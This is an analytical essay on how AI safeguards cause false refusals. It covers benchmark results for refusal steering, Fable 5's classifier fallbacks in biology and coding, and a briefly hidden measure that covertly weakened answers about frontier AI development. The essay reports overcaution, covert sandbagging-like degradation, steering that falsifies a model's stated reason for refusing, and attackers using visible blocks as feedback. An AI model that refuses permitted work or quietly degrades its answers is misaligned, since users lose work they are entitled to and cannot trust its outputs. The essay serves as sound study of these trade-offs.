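Suppose the damage from answering a harmful request is 999 times the benefit lost by blocking a harmless one. The developer should then block any request with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, even though about 999 out of 1,000 blocks just above that threshold will be false refusals.

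Anthropic justified its biology margin on the grounds that misuse could be catastrophic and that harmful and useful work can look alike. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom.

Nobody can measure H, which weakens this reasoning. A developer can justify almost any number of false refusals by assuming a large enough H.

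Anthropic also argues that the alternative was to delay Fable 5 by weeks or months. This argument is fairly convincing for users of the Claude apps, whose flagged requests go to a weaker model they would have been using anyway. It is less convincing for developers whose software receives an error instead.

### Why most flags can be false

Harmful requests are rare, so an accurate classifier can still be wrong about most of the exchanges it flags. Suppose that 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, and that a classifier flags 500 exchanges, including 95 of the harmful ones. It has caught 95% of the harmful exchanges and stopped only 405 of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 0.04%. Yet 405 of its 500 flags, or 81%, are false. As a formula:

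P(harmful | flagged) = P(flagged | harmful) × P(harmful) ÷ P(flagged) = 0.95 × 0.0001 ÷ 0.0005 = 0.19

If harmful exchanges were ten times as common, the same classifier would flag 950 harmful exchanges and about 405 harmless ones, so only 30% of its flags would be false. The share of false flags therefore depends on who is using the model as well as on the classifier.

Rates also change with the unit. The 500 flags in the example are 0.05% of exchanges, which is also the rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their final system on real traffic. If a session has 20 exchanges and each has an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, the chance of at least one flag in the session is

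1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰ ≈ 1%

For a session of 100 exchanges, it is nearly 5%.

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% figure, which counts exchanges. If each session had 20 independent exchanges, flags in 5% of sessions would mean flags in about 0.26% of exchanges, which is about five times the 0.05% rate rather than a hundred times.

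In practice, flags aren't independent, because people tend to ask about the same subjects repeatedly. An average of 5% could mean that every user is interrupted in one session out of 20, or that one user in 20 is interrupted every time. Under Fable 5's original biology rules, the virology student would have been interrupted nearly every time.

### Test sets of harmless lookalikes

Ordinary traffic contains few hard cases, so researchers collect them. XSTest, from 2023, has ten kinds of harmless prompt, including prompts that use words with two meanings, such as "kill", and questions about historical events. It also has 200 harmful prompts, so a model can't do well on the whole set by answering everything.

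The sets that Chawla and colleagues used include two for measuring false refusals, OR-Bench and JBB-Benign. To make OR-Bench, researchers had language models rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones, and the hard version contains about 1,000 that several models refused. JBB-Benign has 100 harmless requests on the same subjects as a set of 100 harmful ones.

These sets are public and fixed, so developers can tune their models to them. They also aren't matched to the failures a particular safeguard is meant to fix, so they can miss false refusals close to those failures.

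*PatchBench*, published in October 2026, starts from requests that a particular model answered harmfully. The researchers gave eight open models 15,314 prompts from public jailbreak collections. They used a classifier and an AI judge to find the most harmful answers, checked the top candidates by hand, and kept 50 failures per model, 400 in all.

For each failure, a language model then wrote 29 neighbouring prompts. Nineteen make the same harmful request with different wording, language, spelling, punctuation or capitals. The other ten are harmless, with five sharing the original's structure and five reusing its harmful words. If the burglar had asked how to get into a neighbour's house unnoticed, a prompt with the same structure might ask how to get into a neighbour's book club without being pushy. One with the same words might ask how the law defines burglary.

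The researchers tested four steering methods: a fixed refusal vector applied to every request, CAST, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of harmful prompts refused, counting both the originals and their harmful neighbours. The second is the percentage of harmless neighbours that the model still answered.

| Model | No steering | Fixed vector | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
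|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 92.5 / 94.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 73.2 / 95.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.7 / 73.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 65.8 / 94.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 18.0 / 98.6 | 62.5 / 94.5 | 44.6 / 94.6 | 73.6 / 84.2 | 79.7 / 74.8 |

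Every method made every model refuse more harmful prompts but also added false refusals. The best result came from AlphaSteer on Qwen, where refusals of harmful prompts more than doubled and the share of harmless neighbours answered fell by only 4.4 percentage points. The worst came from the fixed vector on Gemma, which refused more than 70% of the harmless neighbours.

No method was best in every case. On Llama 4 Scout, by far the largest model, AlphaSteer stopped the most harmful prompts but also caused the most false refusals. The fixed vector caused few false refusals but stopped fewer harmful prompts.

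The results for Llama 3.1 8B are much worse than those the methods' designers reported. With AdaSteer, the model answered 97.8% of harmless lookalikes in Zhao and colleagues' tests and 65.3% of the harmless neighbours in *PatchBench*. With AlphaSteer, it answered 91.2% of XSTest's safe prompts and 73.8% of the *PatchBench* neighbours. The *PatchBench* team refitted the methods with its own examples and settings, which may explain part of the difference. But its prompts are also closer to the requests that the steering was fitted to stop, as legitimate questions about dangerous subjects often are.

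False refusals also had different causes. AlphaSteer on Llama mostly refused harmless prompts that had the same structure as a harmful one, and rarely refused those that only shared its words. CAST on Gemma had more false refusals on prompts with shared words. A test set made up only of prompts with alarming words would have missed most of AlphaSteer's false refusals on Llama.

A language model wrote the neighbours, so the scores could reflect how that model writes. When the researchers had a different model write them, the average scores changed little, although CAST's score for harmless prompts fell from 80.3% to 73.9%. Their automatic judge agreed with people on 92.6% of 202 replies. It missed refusals more often than it mistook other replies for refusals, so the true number of false refusals may be slightly higher.

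### Why an exam missed the damage

The researchers also gave four of the models the MMLU exam. With CAST, Llama's score fell by 0.07 percentage points, while the share of harmless neighbours it answered fell by 26.3 points. For Gemma, the drops were 0.52 and 22.0 points. A developer who checked only the exam would have concluded that CAST had almost no side effects.

The most likely reason is that few exam questions look like the harmful requests, so the gate seldom turns on the steering. Epifantsev and colleagues also found that models refuse far less when they have to answer with a letter, so a multiple-choice exam may hide refusals that would appear in conversation.

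The exam can also show damage that the neighbouring prompts don't show. With AlphaSteer, Mistral answered 95.8% of its harmless neighbouring prompts but scored 10.3 points lower on the exam. Steering can make answers worse without making the model refuse, and the *PatchBench* scores count only refusals.

### Fable 5's blocks

The average was less than 5% of sessions, but the rate varied widely between subjects. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests models on coding tasks they carry out by typing commands, Anthropic reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials triggered a safeguard, after which Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task.

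| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (same model, fewer safeguards) | 88.0% |
| Fable 5 | 84.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% |

The safeguards lowered Fable 5's score by 3.7 points, about 70% of the underlying model's lead over Opus 4.8. Some of the affected trials may have involved work that Anthropic means to block, so they may not all have been false refusals. Another test, ProgramBench, requires the model to rebuild a program from its compiled form. Anthropic published no separate Fable 5 score for it because the classifiers block that kind of task.

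The classifier that Anthropic added for the July redeployment increased false refusals in coding, though they later declined. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic measured false refusals on real cybersecurity traffic that an AI grader had judged purely defensive. The new safeguards blocked significantly less of this traffic than Fable 5's did, but more than those of Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks.

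The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Users can now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or teach them biology, and healthcare workers can get more help with clinical tasks. The 85% includes correct fallbacks, but most of the fallbacks that disappeared were probably false refusals, because Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research.

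The virology student should now get an answer to a textbook question, while a professional virologist may still not. Drug development also remains blocked.

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports the same 85% reduction for medical and biology questions with Fable 5.1. The figure probably refers to the August improvement rather than a further one, since Anthropic says Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

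Coding performance still suffers too. Kelly writes on the blog of the software vendor Waxell that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on the newer Terminal-Bench 4.0 with its production safeguards on, while Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, many cybersecurity and biology queries to the latest Fable model still go to less capable models when its safeguards flag them.

As cheaper models improve, they get the same restrictions. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 has no biology fallback, but that the more capable Opus 5.5 has classifiers similar to Fable 5's and passes the same kinds of dual-use request to Opus 5.

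### What outside testers found

Many users complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad, as Anthropic acknowledged. Independent testers also couldn't easily tell how much of a score came from Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* collects their experiences from the first days after launch.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, found that about 8% of the tasks in its main index, most of them science questions, fell back to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 still came first with those answers included.

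Vals AI, another testing company, scored Fable 5 twice. One score included Opus 4.8's answers to flagged questions, and the other counted every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, the set of very hard science questions, the scores were 93.18% and 55.56%, which took Fable 5 from second place to 94th. The only difference was how Vals AI treated refusals, so about 38% of the whole set must have been questions that Fable 5's safeguards flagged and Opus 4.8 answered correctly. The same change lowered the company's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so the index, like the average over sessions, almost hid a severe problem in one subject.

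In Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the safeguards interrupted about 35% of tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% when Fable 5 worked alone and 17.6% when Opus 4.8 took over. The interrupted tasks may also have been harder, so the switch to a weaker model doesn't necessarily explain the whole gap.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, didn't test the model because Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, and the foundation refused to share its private questions on those terms. No false refusal rate includes tests that the safeguards prevent in this way.

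A small anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 MMLU questions to Fable 5, with 15 from each of eight subjects. The safeguards blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The blocks were concentrated in a few subjects:

| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
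| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. The overall rate of 36% depends mostly on which subjects were chosen, and with so few questions, the difference between high-school biology and virology could be chance. The pattern fits Anthropic's description of a classifier set to catch nearly all biology, so it points more to a very wide margin than to a malfunction. The biology results probably predate the August update.

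None of the computer security questions triggered a block, although the cyber safeguards interrupted many coding tasks. The cyber classifier may react to practical work more than to textbook knowledge. Asking for a single-letter answer can suppress a model's own refusals, but it didn't stop a separate classifier from blocking questions.

Some blocks seemed to have nothing to do with the user's message. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes users whose first message led to a fallback, and cites a report by Mike Famulare, who models diseases at an institute within the Gates Foundation. The headline is misleading because the 5% covers all fallbacks, not just those triggered by greetings. Anthropic says in its help article for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 that the checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and search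 results. If Fable 5's checks work the same way, a disease modeller's stored notes could trigger a fallback before the modeller has asked anything about disease.

### What the user gets instead

A false refusal costs the user the difference between the answer they should have had and whatever they got.

With a flat refusal, users lose the whole answer, and the resulting error may also stop a larger job. According to the anonymous test, when several copies of a model work together, a single blocked request can halt the session that started them. Hyrax (2026) reports that with fallback, only the copy that hits the refusal moves to Opus, and the others continue on Fable 5.

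The GPQA scores give a rough measure of how much fallback helps. Mythos 5 scored 94.1% without safeguards in Anthropic's own test. Compared with that, Vals AI's scores for Fable 5 suggest that fallback lowers the score by about one point and flat refusal by about 38, though the two testers' methods may differ. The weaker model is therefore nearly as good on exam questions. It is a worse substitute on tasks where the stronger model has a large lead, which are often why people choose the stronger model.

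After a fallback with Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. The flagged message stays in the conversation, so it may trigger another fallback. To discourage organised attacks on the safeguards, Anthropic also charges users for requests that its biology classifiers stop before any answer appears. It says that false positives are rarest in the categories it charges for.

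A model can also give a partial answer. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced a training method called *safe completions* with GPT-5. Earlier training had taught models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either help fully or refuse. The newer method judges the reply instead. It rewards helpful replies and penalises content that breaks the safety rules, with larger penalties for more serious harm. OpenAI reported that this made GPT-5 both safer and more helpful on dual-use requests than o3, which was trained the earlier way.

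With this approach, a virology student who asks how to grow a dangerous virus might get an explanation of how such viruses reproduce and why laboratories restrict work on them, but not a procedure for growing them. The model doesn't have to guess whether the student is honest, because the answer should be safe for anyone. The model learns this behaviour in training, so it is neither a nudge nor a block. A separate classifier can still stop the reply.

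A partial answer can leave out too little, as when Fable 5.1 withheld a drug dose but gave related practical detail. An attacker can also combine several partial answers, as Trajectory Labs did with harmless pieces from Fable 5.1. A flat refusal reveals less, but it is the worst result for someone with a good reason to ask.

Making false refusals less damaging can also make them more common. In the rule for deciding when to block, answering with a weaker model reduces B, the benefit that a harmless user loses. If the weaker model's answer preserves 90% of the benefit, the threshold for blocking falls from a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm to about 1 in 10,000, and the developer can justify flagging many more requests that are almost certainly harmless.

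## What users and developers can see

Someone who gets a weaker answer, or none, can reword the request, switch to another model or complain, but only if they know that a safeguard was involved. How visible a safeguard is depends on whether users learn that it intervened, whether they get the true reason, and whether people outside the company can inspect the rule.

These are the usual answers for three of the methods:

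| Method | Notice that something intervened | True reason | Rule open to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Rarely | Only if the model gives it | Yes, if the developer publishes the prompt |
| Steering vector | Rarely | Only if the model gives it | Barely, because the rule is a list of numbers |
| Classifier | Often, because the software can add one | Usually a broad category | Partly, if the developer publishes its policy |

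### What each method gives away

With any refusal, the homeowner can see that the question wasn't answered. But a refusal caused by a nudge reads like any other reply from the model, so the homeowner can't tell that the model would have answered without the nudge.

System prompts are written in ordinary language, so readers can check a published one for instructions to refuse, though they can't be sure that the model follows them. The Claude app's instruction about self-harm as a way of coping, for example, only partly worked. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude models, while other labs mostly keep theirs private, according to Lawfare, a site about law and security. Companies that build products on someone else's model also write their own system prompts, which their customers seldom see. Readers would learn almost nothing from a published learned prompt, like the one Zheng and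 colleagues trained, because the real words nearest to it are those of the handwritten original.

A steering vector is harder still to inspect. Anyone can add the vector to an open model and watch what happens, but outsiders have to rely on the developer's description of what it does in a closed model. Developers could disclose that they use steering. A gated system records when it adds the vector, so it could also show users a message each time.

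A classifier's decision is a separate event in the software, so a notice is easy to add. The classifier's rule exists as both a written policy and a trained network. Outsiders can read only the policy, and the network can change while the policy stays the same. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Timothy B. Lee reports that asking Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after its launch triggered a fallback to Opus 4.8. By the time his article came out, the same question got a normal answer.

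### Fable 5's notices

The Claude apps name the model that took over. In the developer interface, a blocked request returns a reason that includes a machine-readable category, according to Anthropic's June system card. If the developer has turned on automatic fallback, the response records the switch instead. In some other Claude products, users can't turn fallback off, and the software logs each switch.

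Only the notice in the apps is certain to reach the user. If another company builds a study aid on Fable 5, the people using it depend on that company to pass the information along, and the company may only record it in a log file.

The category is accurate but gives little detail. If the classifiers block a request for a secure login page, the developer learns that the subject was cybersecurity, but not which words caused the block or whether the request fell inside the deliberate safety margin. More detail would help developers reword their requests, but it would also help attackers reword theirs.

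### The limits that users couldn't see

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it promised to tell users whenever a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation fell back to Opus 4.8. (Distillation means training one model on another's output to copy its abilities.) The announcement left out a further restriction, which Anthropic described on page 13 of the 319-page system card.

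This restriction covered work on building the most advanced language models, such as setting up their initial training, spreading it over many machines, or designing specialised chips. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original wording, since removed, that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still write the reply, but Anthropic would make it less effective by modifying the prompt, adding steering vectors or using *parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, which trains a small number of weights instead of the whole model.

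Developers can use the same tools to elicit refusals, but here Anthropic used them to degrade answers. A student who asked how to speed up the training of a large model would have received an answer, possibly a plausible one, with no sign that Fable 5 could do better. If the model had refused, the student would at least have known to look elsewhere.

Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations might have been large. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic, the measure would have affected up to 30% of their requests, or up to 3% if they sent 1% of traffic.

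According to the card, the aim was to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a written ban does little to stop people willing to break it.

Protests began within hours of the launch. Anthropic kept the restriction but announced late the next day that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they did for the other subjects, and that the developer interface would return a reason.

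Fable 5's original card disclosed the hidden measure and ruled out a switch to another model. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* wrongly reported that Fable 5 had quietly passed requests to a lesser model and that the documentation hadn't disclosed this. Nobody could have told which account was right from Fable 5's replies, because they showed no sign of either the measure or a switch.

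Anthropic then revised the card. The list of changes for 11 June records that the company replaced the earlier safeguard, but the revised section no longer includes the original description or the traffic estimate. Readers who want to know exactly what the old rule was have to rely on copies such as Willison's.

### The argument for hiding a safeguard

Anthropic explained its original choice in a statement on X, which Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces. The argument runs roughly as follows:

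1. People can probe a visible safeguard, because they can see when it triggers.
2. A visible safeguard therefore has to be more robust. That takes time, and a developer in a hurry has to make up for it with a wider safety margin, which means more false positives.
3. An invisible safeguard is harder to probe, so it can target a narrower set of requests.
4. Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 quickly and safely, with few false positives.
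5. So it should make this safeguard invisible.

Suppose a classifier scores a rival company's requests at 0.9 and a student's at 0.7, and the threshold is 0.8. If the rival can see each flag, it can keep rewording its requests until they score 0.75 and get through. The developer then has to lower the threshold, perhaps to 0.65 to leave some room, which also flags the student's requests. If the rival never sees a flag, it has less reason to reword its requests, so the threshold can stay at 0.8.

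There is good evidence that attackers use visible blocks as feedback. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5, the automated attacker went back to an earlier point whenever the safeguards stopped it. It could do this only because it could tell when it had been blocked.

The claim about invisible safeguards is weaker. A rival could run the code that Fable 5 wrote, measure how well it worked and compare it with another model's. This is slower and less certain than reading a notice, so hiding the safeguard does make probing harder. But a well-funded company could afford such tests more easily than the student could, so the organisations the safeguard targeted were probably the best able to detect it.

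Outsiders also couldn't check that there were "very few false positives", and users don't complain about false positives they can't see. The anonymous test that counted Fable 5's blocks on 120 exam questions was possible only because the blocks were visible. Such testers do much the same thing as attackers, sending many requests and noting which ones fail, so a developer that hides its safeguard from attackers also hides it from testers. The developer could still let a few trusted evaluators see the flags in confidence.

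The argument also omits an option that Anthropic was using at the time. For biology, Anthropic started with a very broad, visible classifier so that people could use Fable 5 while it worked on a narrower one. Anthropic therefore needed secrecy only to have both speed and few false positives, and after the reversal it accepted more false positives. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a spokesperson warned users to expect them.

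### What the critics objected to

Much of the anger was about trust. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model which becomes less intelligent without notifying the user is "categorically misaligned". Lambert also asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it had for the other subjects.

The damage to trust can extend well beyond the affected requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of Fable 5's traffic concerns AI development, and that the hidden measure affects 1.5% of those requests, which is 0.03% of all traffic. Suppose also that Fable 5 gives a poor answer to 10% of the unaffected requests through ordinary mistakes. The share of poor answers that come from the safeguard is then

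0.015 ÷ (0.015 + 0.985 × 0.10) ≈ 13%

So about seven in eight poor answers would be genuine mistakes, but the user couldn't tell which, and might reasonably suspect all of them. Anthropic's users already had some reason for suspicion. Goldman reports that earlier in 2026 many had complained about quiet changes to the coding tool Claude Code that developers said made it work worse.

Hidden degradation also interferes with research. Understanding AI reports that critics worried academics could no longer test Fable 5 properly. Visible fallback had let Vals AI score Fable 5 both with and without Opus 4.8's answers. With hidden degradation, a tester would get a single score and wouldn't know how many weakened answers it included. Engadget points out that customers would also have paid full price for those answers.

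The hidden measure gave selected users something worse than the product they had been led to expect. In Anthropic's defence, every developer shapes its model's answers in training without announcing each effect, and the line between that and the hidden measure isn't perfectly sharp. But training determines what the product normally does, and people can learn that by using it.

Other objections had little to do with secrecy. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai pointed out that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its best model for frontier AI research while limiting everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power. He proposed instead that the leading lab stop using its top model for such work and let others use it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the episode strengthened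 the view that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, a former co-leader of Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared the limits would also hold back AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

A notice does not resolve any of these objections. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of restriction. Lambert wrote in a note added to the Interconnects article that the new policy addressed a key concern but did not fully repair the broken trust.

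Anthropic conceded only the point about secrecy. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and wrote, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why."

Explaining a restriction to users is harder than making it visible. In the system card, Anthropic cited the pace of AI development and the risk from less careful developers. After the reversal, its spokesperson also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the company wanted to keep foreign adversaries from eroding the lead that the US and its allies hold in advanced chips and the software that runs them. Lambert suspected that Anthropic was protecting its own market position. Anthropic could have had all of these motives. A user whose request falls back now learns that it concerned frontier model development, but no notice could show which motive mattered most.

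### Effects on the model itself

Anthropic also checked whether the hidden measure might be bad for the model. The company is uncertain whether Claude has experiences that matter morally, and its system cards include a section on the model's welfare.

According to the June card, early prototypes of the safeguard caused apparent distress in deployed copies of Mythos 5, the version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The prototypes made its reasoning fail repeatedly, in a way that resembled *answer thrashing*, in which a model keeps switching between answers. Anthropic then tracked distress through outward signs and probes on the model's activations. The version of the safeguard it launched caused no more apparent distress than the model showed without it.

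Anthropic also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic reports that it had resolved the central ones by launch. Mythos 5 stated a preference for the later version of the safeguards, which forwards requests to a weaker model, over the original, which altered Mythos 5's abilities. It still expressed some concerns about the later version.

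This is weak evidence about welfare because the section gives no figures, doesn't list the concerns, and relies on interviews in which Mythos 5 reports on itself. Its answers repeatedly included requests that Anthropic check those reports against its internal states. The evidence of reasoning failures is stronger, and these failures matter even to someone who doubts that a model can suffer. They show that altering a model as it runs can disrupt its reasoning as well as weaken its answers. A block avoids this because it doesn't change the model's activations.

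### Declining openly

The hidden measure was also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out the values the company wants its general-access models to have, including honesty. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage about partial help. If Claude helps with a task, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". *Sandbagging* means deliberately doing worse than one can. Claude need not give its reasons for declining, but it should be open about not helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector".

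This standard requires a notice but not a reason. An elicited refusal meets it even when the model explains nothing, and so does visible fallback, but the hidden measure did not. Strictly, the passage is about what Claude chooses to do, whereas here Anthropic's software lowered the quality of the answer, perhaps without the model being able to detect it. In either case, though, the user receives a deliberately weakened answer and has good reason to think it is the best available.

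Askell and Carlsmith also write that clear rules are more transparent and predictable, and make violations easier to spot, but can't anticipate every situation. For most purposes they prefer to give Claude good judgement. A classifier's written policy is closer to a clear rule, so outsiders can read it in advance and complain when a block doesn't match it. A model that decides for itself whether to refuse is harder to predict, but the homeowner can ask it what the problem was and tell it about the thefts.

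Using a separate system doesn't guarantee openness either. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some ChatGPT messages on sensitive or emotional subjects to a different model from the one the user had chosen. Many of the people affected had chosen GPT-4o, an older model whose style they liked, and they noticed that some replies had changed. OpenAI had announced earlier that month that it would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, but ChatGPT didn't indicate each switch in the conversation. After complaints, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, publicly explained the system and said that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

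This was a block in the sense used here, because a decision outside the chosen model kept it from answering. OpenAI wanted more careful answers, whereas Fable 5's hidden measure was meant to weaken them. But both companies had described their measures in general terms and left users to guess when they applied. By 2026, OpenAI had become more open about its blocks on cybersecurity requests, and ChatGPT users can see those blocks.

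### Whether a steered model gives its real reason

A refusal often comes with an explanation, and after steering the explanation may be wrong, as it was when Gemma called yoga dangerous.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, studied two reasons models give for refusing, which are that they lack the knowledge to answer and that answering would be unsafe. The researchers built 213 sets of four closely matched questions. The questions in one set might all ask how to find someone's phone number. The model should refuse for lack of knowledge if the person is fictional, and for safety if the person is real and private. The other two questions change the target so that the model can properly answer.

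They tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and a version of each that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. For each kind of refusal, they found a direction by subtraction, using matching answerable questions for comparison, as Arditi and colleagues had. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on the model.

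Each direction therefore has a large part in common with the other and a smaller part of its own. If the cosine similarity is c and each direction has length 1, the sizes are

- shared part = √((1 + c) ÷ 2)
- specific part = √((1 − c) ÷ 2)

If two refusal directions of unit length have a cosine similarity of 0.75, each has a component of about 0.94 along their shared part and 0.35 along their difference. The shared part made general refusal words such as "sorry" and "regret" more likely. The difference separated words about what information is available, such as "presently", from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". The specific parts became distinct mainly in the last layers, so Son and colleagues suggest that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds.

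Adding either direction to questions that the models would normally answer generally increased refusals, by a lot in the further-trained Llama and by less in Gemma. On a matched pair of questions, adding only the part specific to knowledge shifted the explanations towards missing information, and adding only the part specific to safety shifted them towards harm. A developer could in principle use this to make a model tell the homeowner either that it has no reliable information about burglaries or that the question is unsafe, but the real reason for the refusal would be that software had changed the model's activations.

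The evidence for this effect on explanations is a few sample replies to that one pair of questions. Son and colleagues didn't measure how often it happens, and all three models are small. The effect is consistent with Joad and colleagues' finding that steering along different refusal directions mainly changes how a refusal reads.

A steered model's explanation can still be partly right. This would be the case if the model already represented the burglar's request as harmful and the vector only added enough to change the outcome. The reasons given in ordinary refusals could also be accurate, because the last layers could use what earlier layers have computed about the request. The results don't rule this out.

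A developer who wants to give the true reason for a refusal can do so in software instead of relying on the model. In gated steering, the software could show the user what kind of request triggered the vector, much as Fable 5's interface returns a category, and the model could write the rest of the reply.
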